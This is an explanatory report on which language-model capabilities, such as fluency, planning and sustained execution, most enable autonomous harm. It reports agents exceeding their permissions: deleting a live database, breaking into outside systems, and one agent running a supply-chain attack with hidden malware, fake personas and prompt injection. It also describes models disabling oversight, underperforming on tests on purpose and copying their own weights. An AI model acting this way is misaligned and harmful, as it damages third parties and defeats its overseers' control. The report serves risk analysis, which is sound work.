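# Which capabilities of large language models most enable autonomous harmful action

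## What is harmful action by the model itself, and which capabilities are compared?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system that learns patterns from very large collections of text and uses them to write new text. At first, these models mostly answered questions, and a person decided what to do with the answers. Developers now also connect them to web browsers, email accounts, databases and tools that run code. This lets a model carry out tasks as well as describe them, which means it can also do damage that nobody wanted.

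Researchers have not settled which abilities matter most for a model to cause harm on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that experts disagree about what combination or level of capabilities a model would need before people lost control of it. The candidates include writing persuasively, having extensive knowledge, and staying on track through long tasks. Comparing them requires a definition of the harm and a list of abilities that do not overlap.

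### Three cases

Autonomous harmful action is harm caused by steps that a model chose itself and that no user or developer requested or authorised. This definition emphasises authorisation partly because intent is hard to determine. The risk descriptions in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks with a taxonomy, often leave intent ambiguous or omit it. It is usually easier to establish from the instructions and logs whether someone requested a step.

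A user who asks a model for malware (software that damages or breaks into computers) and gets it is misusing the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from very capable AI, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Even if the model wrote all the code, a person chose the harm, so the case falls outside the definition of harmful action by the model itself. It would meet the definition if the model, told to attack one company, also attacked another that the user never named. A person can also help with harm that a model initiates. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

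The clearest case of autonomous harmful action is an agent that, while working on a legitimate assignment, breaks into an outside company's computers because something stored there would help it finish. OpenAI agents did roughly this to the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. A person set the goal, and the model chose a way to reach it that nobody had permitted. The model needs no hostile aim of its own. Shah and colleagues would classify this case as misalignment, which they define as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Their use of "knowingly" is broad enough to include a model that doesn't try to hide what it does.

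Loose instructions make it a little harder to tell whether a harmful action was the model's own. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. One could argue that the phrase permitted this, which makes the experiment weaker evidence of autonomous action. The break-in is different, since a user cannot authorise entry to somebody else's computer.

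A coding agent that deletes a database by mistake is the hardest case to classify. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single call to the cloud provider Railway removed the data and the backups. Accounts differ on what the agent was supposed to be doing. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that it was working in a staging environment (a test copy of the system) when it hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it without being asked. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that it misread a command to "clean up unused resources".

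The classification depends on whether there was such a command. If there was, the agent carried it out badly and the case is a malfunction. If there was none, the agent took a destructive step that nobody had requested. The text it produced when PocketOS confronted it supports the second reading, since according to that text nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect staging only. But a model composes such explanations after the event, so they are poor evidence of what produced the action. The most defensible reading is that deleting anything was unauthorised and that losing the live data was a mistake. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a clearer mistake from July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after confusing a live environment with a test one.

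Mistakes should be considered separately from harm a model chooses to cause, because better capabilities affect the two differently. Shah and colleagues name better AI capabilities as one of four main remedies for mistakes, but chosen harm such as breaking into a computer takes competence. Combining the two would show the same ability both causing and preventing harm, making the total hard to interpret.

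Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, draw nearly the same borders with a formula. A scenario *s* consists of a context, a query and a set of tools. An agent is a function *f* that turns the scenario into an action *f(s)*. Out of the set *A* of all possible actions, a subset *A₊* meets human ethical norms, and something has gone wrong whenever *f(s)* lies in *A* but outside *A₊*. Chen and colleagues then sort the failures by cause:

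- Misuse: the scenario is malicious, or somebody has deliberately compromised the agent.
- Malfunction: the scenario is benign and nobody has tampered with the agent, but it is unreliable.
- Misalignment: the scenario is benign and the agent works reliably.

The scheme's example of misalignment is a hospital assistant that summarises patient records. After reading that another ambulance is on the way and staff are waiting, it uploads the records to an outside service to go faster, which nobody asked it to do. The scheme is tidy, but it treats reliability as a fixed property of an agent. The PocketOS agent was reliable enough to write a valid command but not to predict what it would delete.

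Gradual over-reliance on AI also falls outside the definition. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. That may be a serious harm, and people could lose control of important decisions if whole institutions relied on AI this way. But no system in the study did anything it hadn't been asked to do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise separates systemic effects from misuse and misalignment, while warning that the classes overlap and that one kind of risk can trigger another.

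### How a text predictor becomes an agent

On its own, a language model only continues text. If it writes "delete the file", no file is deleted. An agent is the same model inside a loop. Chen and colleagues describe a typical version, which they used in their experiments. The model receives a description of the situation and a list of tools, writes a short piece of reasoning, and names a tool to use. Ordinary software outside the model runs the matching function and adds the result, as text, to what the model has already written. The model then continues from there. The loop repeats until the model writes a marker that the task is complete or reaches a limit on the number of tool calls.

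Developers call the surrounding software scaffolding. It often includes a memory, so that the model can use information from earlier in the task. A model can become an agent without being changed, although developers increasingly train models for this use. Errors have different consequences in an agent, however. In a chat, a reader might catch a wrong guess about how Railway handles deletions, but in the loop the guess became a command within seconds. Errors can also build on one another, because the text the model writes at one step is part of its input at the next.

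Whether the loop ends in harm depends on capability, propensity and access. Capability is what a model can do when it tries. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Access is the tools, permissions, accounts, network connections and computing power it can use. Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same division for loss of control, which occurs, in varying degrees, when people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. They also consider how important the things connected to the system are, so an agent inside a power grid worries them more than one answering customers' questions.

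At PocketOS, access explains much of the damage. Techzine reports that the agent used a token (a digital key) that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions, that Railway required no confirmation, and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. A much weaker model could probably have done as much harm with that token.

Capability and propensity are harder to separate. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies, mainly to judge capabilities, but they concede that some capabilities are difficult to distinguish from propensities. Their list of eight properties includes self-preservation and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), which seem to be at least as much propensities as capabilities. Test scores can also mix the two. In some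 experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would bring restrictions. A low score can therefore reflect a propensity to underperform rather than the limit of what the model can do.

### Five basic abilities

Suppose a tenant's boiler has broken down, and the tenant asks an agent with email, a calendar and a browser to get it repaired.

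*Fluency* is producing well-formed, apt and persuasive language. The agent uses it to write the manufacturer a clear, polite message that gets an answer. *Retrieval* is recalling relevant facts from training or finding them in outside sources. The agent knows from training what the boiler's error code probably means, and it finds the warranty in the tenant's old emails. *Reasoning* is drawing conclusions through intermediate steps, which the model often writes out as a chain of thought. The agent concludes that the manufacturer should pay, because the warranty lasts two years and the boiler is twenty months old. It also concludes that calling the nearby plumber would be convenient but expensive, because the warranty excludes boilers that an outside plumber has opened.

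*Planning* is choosing and ordering actions by their expected consequences for a goal. For example, the agent checks that the spare part is in stock before it books an engineer, and it picks a morning when the tenant will be at home. *Sustained execution* is carrying out a plan over many steps while noticing and repairing errors. When the claim form rejects the serial number, the agent goes back to the photograph, sees that it misread a B as an 8, and resubmits the form. When the engineer cancels three days later, the agent finds another date and keeps track of the part that is already on its way.

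These capabilities are different tasks that one network performs, not separate parts of it. The same network writes the email, recalls the error code and works out who pays, so nobody can remove planning and leave fluency intact. Shah and colleagues note that removing even a single dangerous capability from a model, called unlearning, has so far remained technically elusive and might also damage useful abilities.

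These capabilities overlap. A reasoning system breaks a problem into smaller steps, which is already close to planning. Bengio and colleagues define "autonomous planning" as both developing and executing a strategy, two things that are separate in the division above.

The distinctions are still worth making because a system can be strong in one ability and weak in another. Bengio and colleagues show two systems giving fluent answers to a riddle whose solution is a coffee bean. The system without written reasoning answers "sugar cube" and defends that answer line by line. The reasoning system also considers a pencil and a candle, finds that they fit less well, and chooses the bean. Execution can also lag behind reasoning. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems in early 2026 could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer pieces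 of work.

### The longer list in the *International AI Safety Report*

Bengio and colleagues compare larger units. They list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, call the list non-exhaustive, and define each capability by a system's observable outputs, without assuming anything about whether the system is conscious. The breakdown in the right-hand column of the table is inferred from those definitions and is not their own.

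| Listed capability | What it covers | Basic abilities it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating, using tools despite obstacles | Planning and sustained execution, with reasoning to choose tools and fluency to instruct others |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | Reasoning about what the other party believes, fluency to phrase the falsehood, sustained execution to keep the story consistent |
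| Theory of mind | Inferring people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | Retrieval of learned patterns of human behaviour, reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Accessing and using information about itself, how people can modify it, and where it is running | Retrieval, reasoning, and planning once the model acts on the information |
| Oversight evasion | Circumventing or disabling monitoring | Situational awareness, planning, sustained execution |
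| Persuasion | Convincing others to believe or do something | Fluency, retrieval of supporting facts, theory of mind |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself | Retrieval of technical knowledge, planning, and above all sustained execution |

Uuk and colleagues subdivide two of the rows in ways that support the inference. They split situational awareness into self-knowledge, inference and action, which correspond fairly closely to retrieval, reasoning and planning. A model has to retrieve facts about itself, infer from clues that it is probably being tested, and act accordingly. They split replication into exfiltration (copying the weights to an outside server) and adaptation (coping with the new environment afterwards).

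The parts of replication can develop at different speeds. Bengio and colleagues report a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been led to believe was its own code and weights to new servers. Yet models at the time could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. Setting up somewhere new takes longer than copying files and involves one unexpected obstacle after another, so it depends on sustained execution and access.

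Deception and oversight evasion fit the list less well because Bengio and colleagues define both as behaviours. A model that could deceive but never does would have the capability in the sense used above without showing the behaviour they define.

The items also depend on one another. Uuk and colleagues link both replication and strategic deception to situational awareness, because a model can hardly copy itself without knowing something about itself, or fake a test result without recognising the test. Ranking the seven would therefore count planning and reasoning several times. An ability that appears in many rows is not necessarily decisive, since fluency also appears in several, and models were already fluent when they could do little more than chat.

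## What does it mean for one capability to enable harm more than another?

The claim that planning enables more harm than fluency could mean at least four things. Planning might be necessary for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, or sufficient for one. It might be the weakness that currently limits most agents. Or it might be the ability that differs most between dangerous and safe models, whatever part it plays in the break-in.

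### Four meanings of "enables"

A capability is *necessary* if the harm cannot happen without it. For example, an agent must be able to write valid commands to break into a computer through its command line. But most capabilities are necessary only for particular ways of causing a harm. An agent might break into a company's network by persuading an employee to give up a password, which takes persuasive writing, or by exploiting a flaw in the company's software, which takes technical skill and hardly any persuasion.

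A capability is *sufficient* if having it guarantees the harm. No single capability is sufficient, because even an excellent planner does nothing without a goal and a connection to the outside world. A combination can be sufficient, and the PocketOS deletion showed that the capabilities in it need not be advanced.

The *limiting* capability is the one whose improvement would most increase what a model can accomplish. It changes over time, because once developers fix one weak point, another ability becomes the limit. *Progress Report* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggests that strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries may be limiting, because agents were much weaker at these than at easily checked software work.

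Finally, a capability can be the one that best *distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones*. This depends on which models an evaluator compares, since a test is useful only if their scores differ. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that use their own unreleased models, notes that the leading models have increasingly saturated tests of broad knowledge, meaning that nearly all of them score close to the top. It therefore recommends harder tests of multi-step reasoning, abstraction and unfamiliar problems.

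A saturated capability may still be necessary. Rose explained in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that epidemiologists cannot detect a necessary cause of disease by comparing sick people with healthy ones if everyone in the population is equally exposed to it. If everyone in a country smoked equally heavily, the comparison would show only what makes some smokers more susceptible to lung cancer than others, and smoking would seem unrelated to the disease. Likewise, all the leading models of 2026 write fluently, so fluency cannot explain why one of them causes more harm than another, but they might still be unable to cause the same harm without it.

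The reverse mistake is to assume that a capability enables harm because it predicts harm. Scores in mathematics competitions might rise along with the ability to break into computers because developers improve both at once. The scores would then be a good warning sign even if mathematical ability contributed nothing to break-ins.

Which meaning matters depends on the job. A developer trying to block a particular harm should look for a capability the harm requires, while a forecaster needs to know which capability is currently limiting it. An evaluator with little time to screen a new model should choose the test that best separates dangerous models from safe ones.

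### Means, motive and opportunity

Capabilities are only part of what produces a harmful action. Delaney and colleagues organise the rest with a scheme familiar from criminal investigations:

- *Means*: whether the model has the technical ability to cause the harm, including the ability to do it covertly.
- *Motive*: whether the model is inclined to cause it.
- *Opportunity*: whether the model could get the chance to cause it undetected, given its permissions, the monitoring and other safeguards.

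Means, motive and opportunity correspond roughly to capability, propensity and access. Opportunity is a little broader than access, since two agents with the same permissions have different opportunities if a person checks only one of them. Motive, like propensity, doesn't require malice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the same three headings but defines opportunity more simply, as whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards.

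Delaney and colleagues write that harm requires skill, motive and permissions together. A skilled model with a harmful motive cannot attack an outside company from a computer with no connections, and a model with every permission but no harmful motive has no reason to. Multiplying the three scores reflects this, because a zero for any one of them makes the product zero. If an evaluator added the scores instead, a model with no motive could still get a high risk score from its skill and permissions.

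The chance of harm is the chance that a model attempts it, times the chance that an attempt meets an opening, times the chance that the model is skilled enough to use that opening. This multiplication is exact if each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. Evaluators who measure the three separately and multiply the results assume that the factors are independent, which is a much stronger claim.

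A factor can also be very small but not zero. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm on each task, and the tasks are independent. Over 10,000 tasks, the chance that it causes serious harm at least once is about 63%. A safety argument that relies on a near-zero factor therefore has to account for how often the company uses the agent. The argument may also not hold for long. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of means to weaken first, because models keep becoming more capable.

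### A worked example

The same reasoning applies within means, if a harmful task needs several abilities at once. Suppose a model scores 0.95 for language, 0.9 for knowledge, 0.7 for reasoning and 0.2 for sustained execution. The numbers are invented. Each stands for the share of tasks on which that ability is good enough, and for now the failures are independent of one another. The model's overall chance of managing the task is then:

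0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.12

The table compares this product with two other ways of combining the scores.

| Change to the model | Product | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| Language rises from 0.95 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning rises from 0.7 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| Execution rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.4 |

Raising the language score to its maximum increases the product by about 5%. Doubling the execution score doubles the product, even though the model still fails at execution more than half the time. In general, adding *d* to a score *x* raises the product by the fraction *d/x*, so the same gain raises the product most when it is added to the lowest score.

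The average gives a different ranking, with perfecting the model's reasoning above doubling its execution. An average of 0.69 also makes the model look fairly competent, though it would complete the task only about one time in eight. The minimum identifies the weakest ability but doesn't change when the others improve.

Different averages of real scores can diverge just as widely. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averaged GPT-5's published scores in ten areas of cognition in several ways. The ordinary average was 58%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, was 16%, largely because GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories. The 16% is also somewhat arbitrary, because a zero would make the geometric mean zero. Fourati replaced it with a tiny positive number, and a different tiny number would have given a different result.

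The invented example also shows how the meanings of "enables" differ. All four abilities are necessary, none is sufficient, and execution is limiting. Suppose an evaluator compares several models that all score 0.2 for execution and have the same language and knowledge scores, but whose reasoning scores range from 0.4 to 0.7. Their products range from about 0.07 to 0.12. Reasoning accounts for all of the differences between the models, even though execution still limits each model most.

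### Where multiplication goes wrong

Failures are rarely independent. If all four abilities fail on the same hard tasks, the model succeeds whenever its weakest ability is good enough, and its overall success rate is 0.2 instead of 0.12. If the failures overlap as little as possible, they could cover every task, and the rate would be zero. The four scores alone are not enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

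Abilities also tend to improve together from one model to the next. Fourati points to a similar pattern in people, where those who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. If a new model is better at reasoning, planning and execution, and also causes more harm in tests, comparing it with the older model can't show which improvement was responsible.

Which capability is limiting also depends on the test. On shorter tasks, the model in the example might score 0.75 for execution, which would make reasoning, at 0.7, its lowest score. A claim that execution is limiting therefore applies only to tasks of a certain length and difficulty.

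Tools and scaffolding can sometimes make up for a model's weak capabilities. A model with a poor memory can use a search tool, and a programmer can write out a plan in the scaffolding for a model that plans badly. When a task requires a fact, the agent has to get it, but remembering it is only one way. Suppose a model recalls 30% of the facts it needs and a search tool finds 80% of the rest. The agent then has 86% of the facts, so multiplying by 0.3 would badly underestimate it. Delaney and colleagues therefore warn that an argument based on a model's lack of means has to allow for tools and further training.

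Means can also create opportunity. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned behaviour in agents, classifies opportunities by the harmful actions available to an agent "given its capabilities and deployment context". A flaw in a company's software gives an agent an opportunity only if the agent can find it. Better hacking skills therefore increase both means and opportunity, and a permission that was safe to give an older model may be risky to give a more capable one.

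A capability can even change motive. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies measured factors into a single risk score. It reports that motive scores were 18% to 33% higher when the same models reasoned in writing before answering. As an invented example, if reasoning made a model 40% more competent at a harmful task and 25% more likely to attempt it, the risk would rise by 75% (1.4 × 1.25 = 1.75). Measuring only competence would miss almost half of that increase. Better reasoning could also make a model less likely to attempt the task, if it makes the model more likely to notice that it lacks permission.

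### What a clean experiment would vary

The best way to separate these effects is to change one capability and hold everything else fixed. An experimenter would run a single model through the same simulated workplace many times, with the same goal, tools, permissions and monitoring, and change only one ability, such as planning. The experimenter would record attempts and successes separately, because more attempts would suggest a change in motive, while more successes per attempt would suggest a change in means. Because abilities interact, the experimenter would also have to test them together, which takes 16 combinations for four abilities that can each be switched on or off, and 32 for five.

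*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment of nearly this form, although it measured correct answers, not harm. It tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to agents: tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. It scored each component by its Shapley value, the change in accuracy from adding that component, averaged over every order in which the five could be added. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, tool use had a value of +0.177, compared with +0.028 for reasoning. Planning scored −0.029, meaning that adding it lowered accuracy slightly on average.

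The components also interfered with one another. On 100 school mathematics problems, an agent with tools, reasoning and reflection got 43% right. With all five components it got 24%, only slightly better than the 22% it got with tools alone. Multiplying positive scores cannot predict that adding components will make an agent worse.

However, this is weak evidence about planning in general, because the experiment used a small model and short problems, and it varied a planning component in the scaffolding rather than the model's own ability to plan. A clumsy component could interfere with a model that already plans adequately. Which capabilities matter also depends on the task. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), which measures the contributions of planning, reasoning and action modules separately, found that carrying out procedures precisely mattered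 more than strategic planning in geometry problems, while reasoning helped robots divide up work.

Experiments on harm are also limited because nobody can cleanly remove one ability from a trained network. Small and large models differ in almost every way. Removing a search tool changes what a model can access, and stopping an agent after ten steps shortens its work without making it any worse at noticing errors. Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating one ability by switching written reasoning on and off in the same model. But a model can also use the extra text to plan and check its work, so the switch probably alters several of the five basic abilities together.

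## What harm can fluent language do?

Readers tend to take good prose as a sign of good thinking, so they can easily overrate fluency. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) call this inference a fallacy and divide language competence into two kinds.

### Form and function

*Formal* competence is getting the form of language right, such as using "are" in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. *Functional* competence is using language to get things done in the world, which takes reasoning, knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Mahowald and colleagues' examples of this include making requests, cajoling and flattering, so most of the harm that text can do requires functional competence.

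Their evidence for the division comes from the human brain. In brain scans, the areas that respond when people read or produce sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic or think about another person's state of mind. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate machinery in adults does not show that language and thought develop separately. A division in the brain also does not have to exist in a neural network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats that as a question to investigate inside the models.

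In the April 2024 version of their paper, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models' formal English was close to human level while their functional competence was patchy. This distinction is still a good reason not to infer competence from fluent prose. The PocketOS agent, for example, wrote a fluent account of a deletion whose effects it had failed to predict. But the gap between formal and functional competence is now much narrower. Models now out-persuade champion debaters, which is a functional skill, though their sustained execution still lagged behind in early 2026.

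Fluency includes all of formal competence. It also includes some of functional competence, because it extends to persuasive wording. An important question is therefore how much of any harm comes from the wording itself.

### From text to harm

Without tools, a model can have an effect only by getting people to act on its text, which it can do by persuading them, deceiving them or impersonating someone they trust. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) cites an early case in which GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

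Persuasive text works only if the right person sees it, believes it, can do what it asks, and then does it. Good wording helps mostly with belief. Suppose an agent wants a company to pay a false invoice. Any current model can write "Could you approve this before noon?" It is harder to find out which clerk can approve payments, that her manager will be on a flight that morning, and that she checks new suppliers carefully but rarely checks old ones. The agent needs planning and theory of mind to choose whom to persuade, of what, and when.

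Fluent text can also mislead without any such choice. Shi and colleagues imagine a model telling a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement. The same sentence could come from a model that lacks the facts and produces something plausible, one that agrees with the user because training rewarded agreement, or one with an objective that the user's false belief would serve. Shi and colleagues call this strategic deception only if there is evidence that the model pursues an objective, represents misleading the reader as a way to advance it, and selects the text for that reason. Without that evidence, a harmful falsehood is closer to a malfunction than to harm the model chose.

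### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how well models persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supported the work. In four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which.

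In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, a larger effect than any human group had.

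| Human persuaders | Preparation and top prize | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | No preparation, £10 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead, £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice, £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, eight hours of paid research, £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

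Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, though these figures were estimated slightly differently from those in the table.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length had a larger effect. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6). It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

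This suggests the lead came more from supplying a lot of information quickly than from better wording. The evidence is not conclusive, because the restriction changed length and speed together and 13 group averages cannot establish a cause. Accurate retrieval doesn't seem to explain the lead either. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). A model with little factual knowledge might therefore still persuade people if it could produce many plausible claims.

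The fourth experiment measured an action. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading matters for elections, but it matters much less when the persuader needs only one action, such as opening a malicious file.

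The participants were also paid volunteers discussing questions with strangers, and they had almost nothing at stake. An engineer deciding whether to share a password has more to lose and more reason to be suspicious, so the AI's lead probably would not be the same size in that situation.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

Hackenburg and colleagues prompted every AI persuader to persuade and suggested a method. For the policy questions, they recommended giving information, which earlier research had found most effective, and for the donations, concrete facts about what a gift achieves. They also chose whom the AI would talk to, what position it would argue for and when the conversation would take place.

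The results are therefore evidence that models can persuade people, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a model would have a motive to do so. They also leave out most of the planning a model would need to persuade someone for its own purposes. They do suggest that poor wording is unlikely to stop a model that has already found a target and chosen a goal.

Only cases in which nobody asked for persuasion can show whether a model persuades on its own initiative. Even then, the model may not have chosen the effect. A chatbot might shift its users' political views because of a slant it picked up in training, without selecting its words for that purpose. Simulations in which models wrote blackmail threats are more informative because the threats served a goal. The people in those simulations were fictional, but in July 2026 an agent tried to deceive real people.

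### The attack on a software maintainer

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of how well seven models could attack cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions that the test did not allow against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

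According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), that agent found a web domain in the records of its test environment, then found a real developer whose email address used the same domain. It wrongly concluded that infecting two of his projects, myNetwork and myPhotos, would give it control of the system it was supposed to attack. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to compromise the people who use it.

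The agent opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and proposed a change to myNetwork, a network scanner. The change supposedly fixed a crash but contained hidden code that would install malware. The agent also emailed two developers under invented names, and some of the emails carried malicious downloads. With a stolen password, it could have approved the change itself.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, noticed the change and posted a public warning. The agent edited the code and insisted that it was harmless. It then created a second account for "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, who claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The agent planned to post this review a few minutes after its own reply so that the two would look independent, according to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical paper, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison,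 2026).

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude to help him assess it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". The sequence lasted about 34 hours. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

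Experts disagree about how much this shows. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that people had asked the system to hack and it did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when those routes look useful. Mitchell is right that the set-up made this behaviour more likely. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and wrong instructions in some runs made the task look impossible by the intended route. But agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions, and AISI could not have given permission on behalf of Demir or the maintainer. The attack therefore counts as autonomous harmful action, although it failed. Whether the agent knowingly deceived real people is less clear, since its written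 reasoning sometimes referred to the real world and sometimes to a test.

### Which part was fluency?

The agent's denials and fake review depended on fluency, and they nearly worked on Demir. Clumsy messages might have given the agent away sooner. But the sentences were simple enough that models several years older could have written them. Inventing a second reviewer, and delaying the review so that it looked independent, required planning and an understanding of what onlookers would believe. The agent used retrieval to find the developer and faulty reasoning to choose him. It also needed technical skill to make the malware, and it had to keep going for more than a day after setbacks.

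Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of its 35. Both models write well, so fluency also doesn't explain this difference. The nine runs are not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The agent failed because Demir could check its central claim by running the code, so he did not have to judge which side argued better. Participants in the persuasion experiments showed little ability to tell true claims from false ones in conversation. Persuasive text is probably most dangerous where checking is slow or expensive, or where nobody thinks to check. AISI says that in several cases human vigilance was the only difference between failure and success.

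In testing, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra used the same tactic as Mythos 5. AISI (2026) reported in September that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The security company Socket, summarizing OpenAI's documentation, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model also created fake identities in simulated attacks on maintainers.

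### Text that other agents read

In a bug report on myPhotos, the Mythos 5 agent also hid instructions meant for the developer's AI coding assistant to read and run. This technique, called prompt injection, is an exception to the rule that a model without tools must act through people. Another agent with tools can read the text and carry out the action, even if the text would not convince a human.

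Language also lets agents coordinate without anyone building a channel for it. The AISI agents left one another public notes on GitHub with offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing accounts, much as the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in used a message board. Such notes need to be clear but not eloquent. Knowing what another agent will need and where it will look is harder than writing them.

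### Fluency without the other abilities

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even a chatbot with no tools has an audience. A model that slanted its answers on its own initiative could mislead people without fake accounts, an elaborate plan or false statements. Shi and colleagues use the term "pragmatic distortion" for true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. Only three of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed touched on it, so a slant of this kind could spread widely before anyone measured it.

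Fluent text might have a small effect on each person, since a single conversation designed to persuade left a shift of only 1.9 points months later. Hackenburg and colleagues do not establish whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase such shifts, which is the main uncertainty about how much harm fluent text could do alone.

Fluency alone is much less suited to harms that require a specific person to do a specific thing. A chatbot cannot choose who opens a conversation with it, and to contact anyone else it needs an account and a way past identity checks. The agent that attacked myNetwork had both, along with working malware, but it still could not convince a student who ran the code.

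## What do knowledge and retrieval add?

The Mythos 5 agent that attacked myNetwork needed facts as well as convincing messages. It presumably knew from training how developers propose changes to one another's software. It found a web domain in the records of its test environment, then looked outside that environment for a developer whose email address used the domain.

### Three kinds of retrieval

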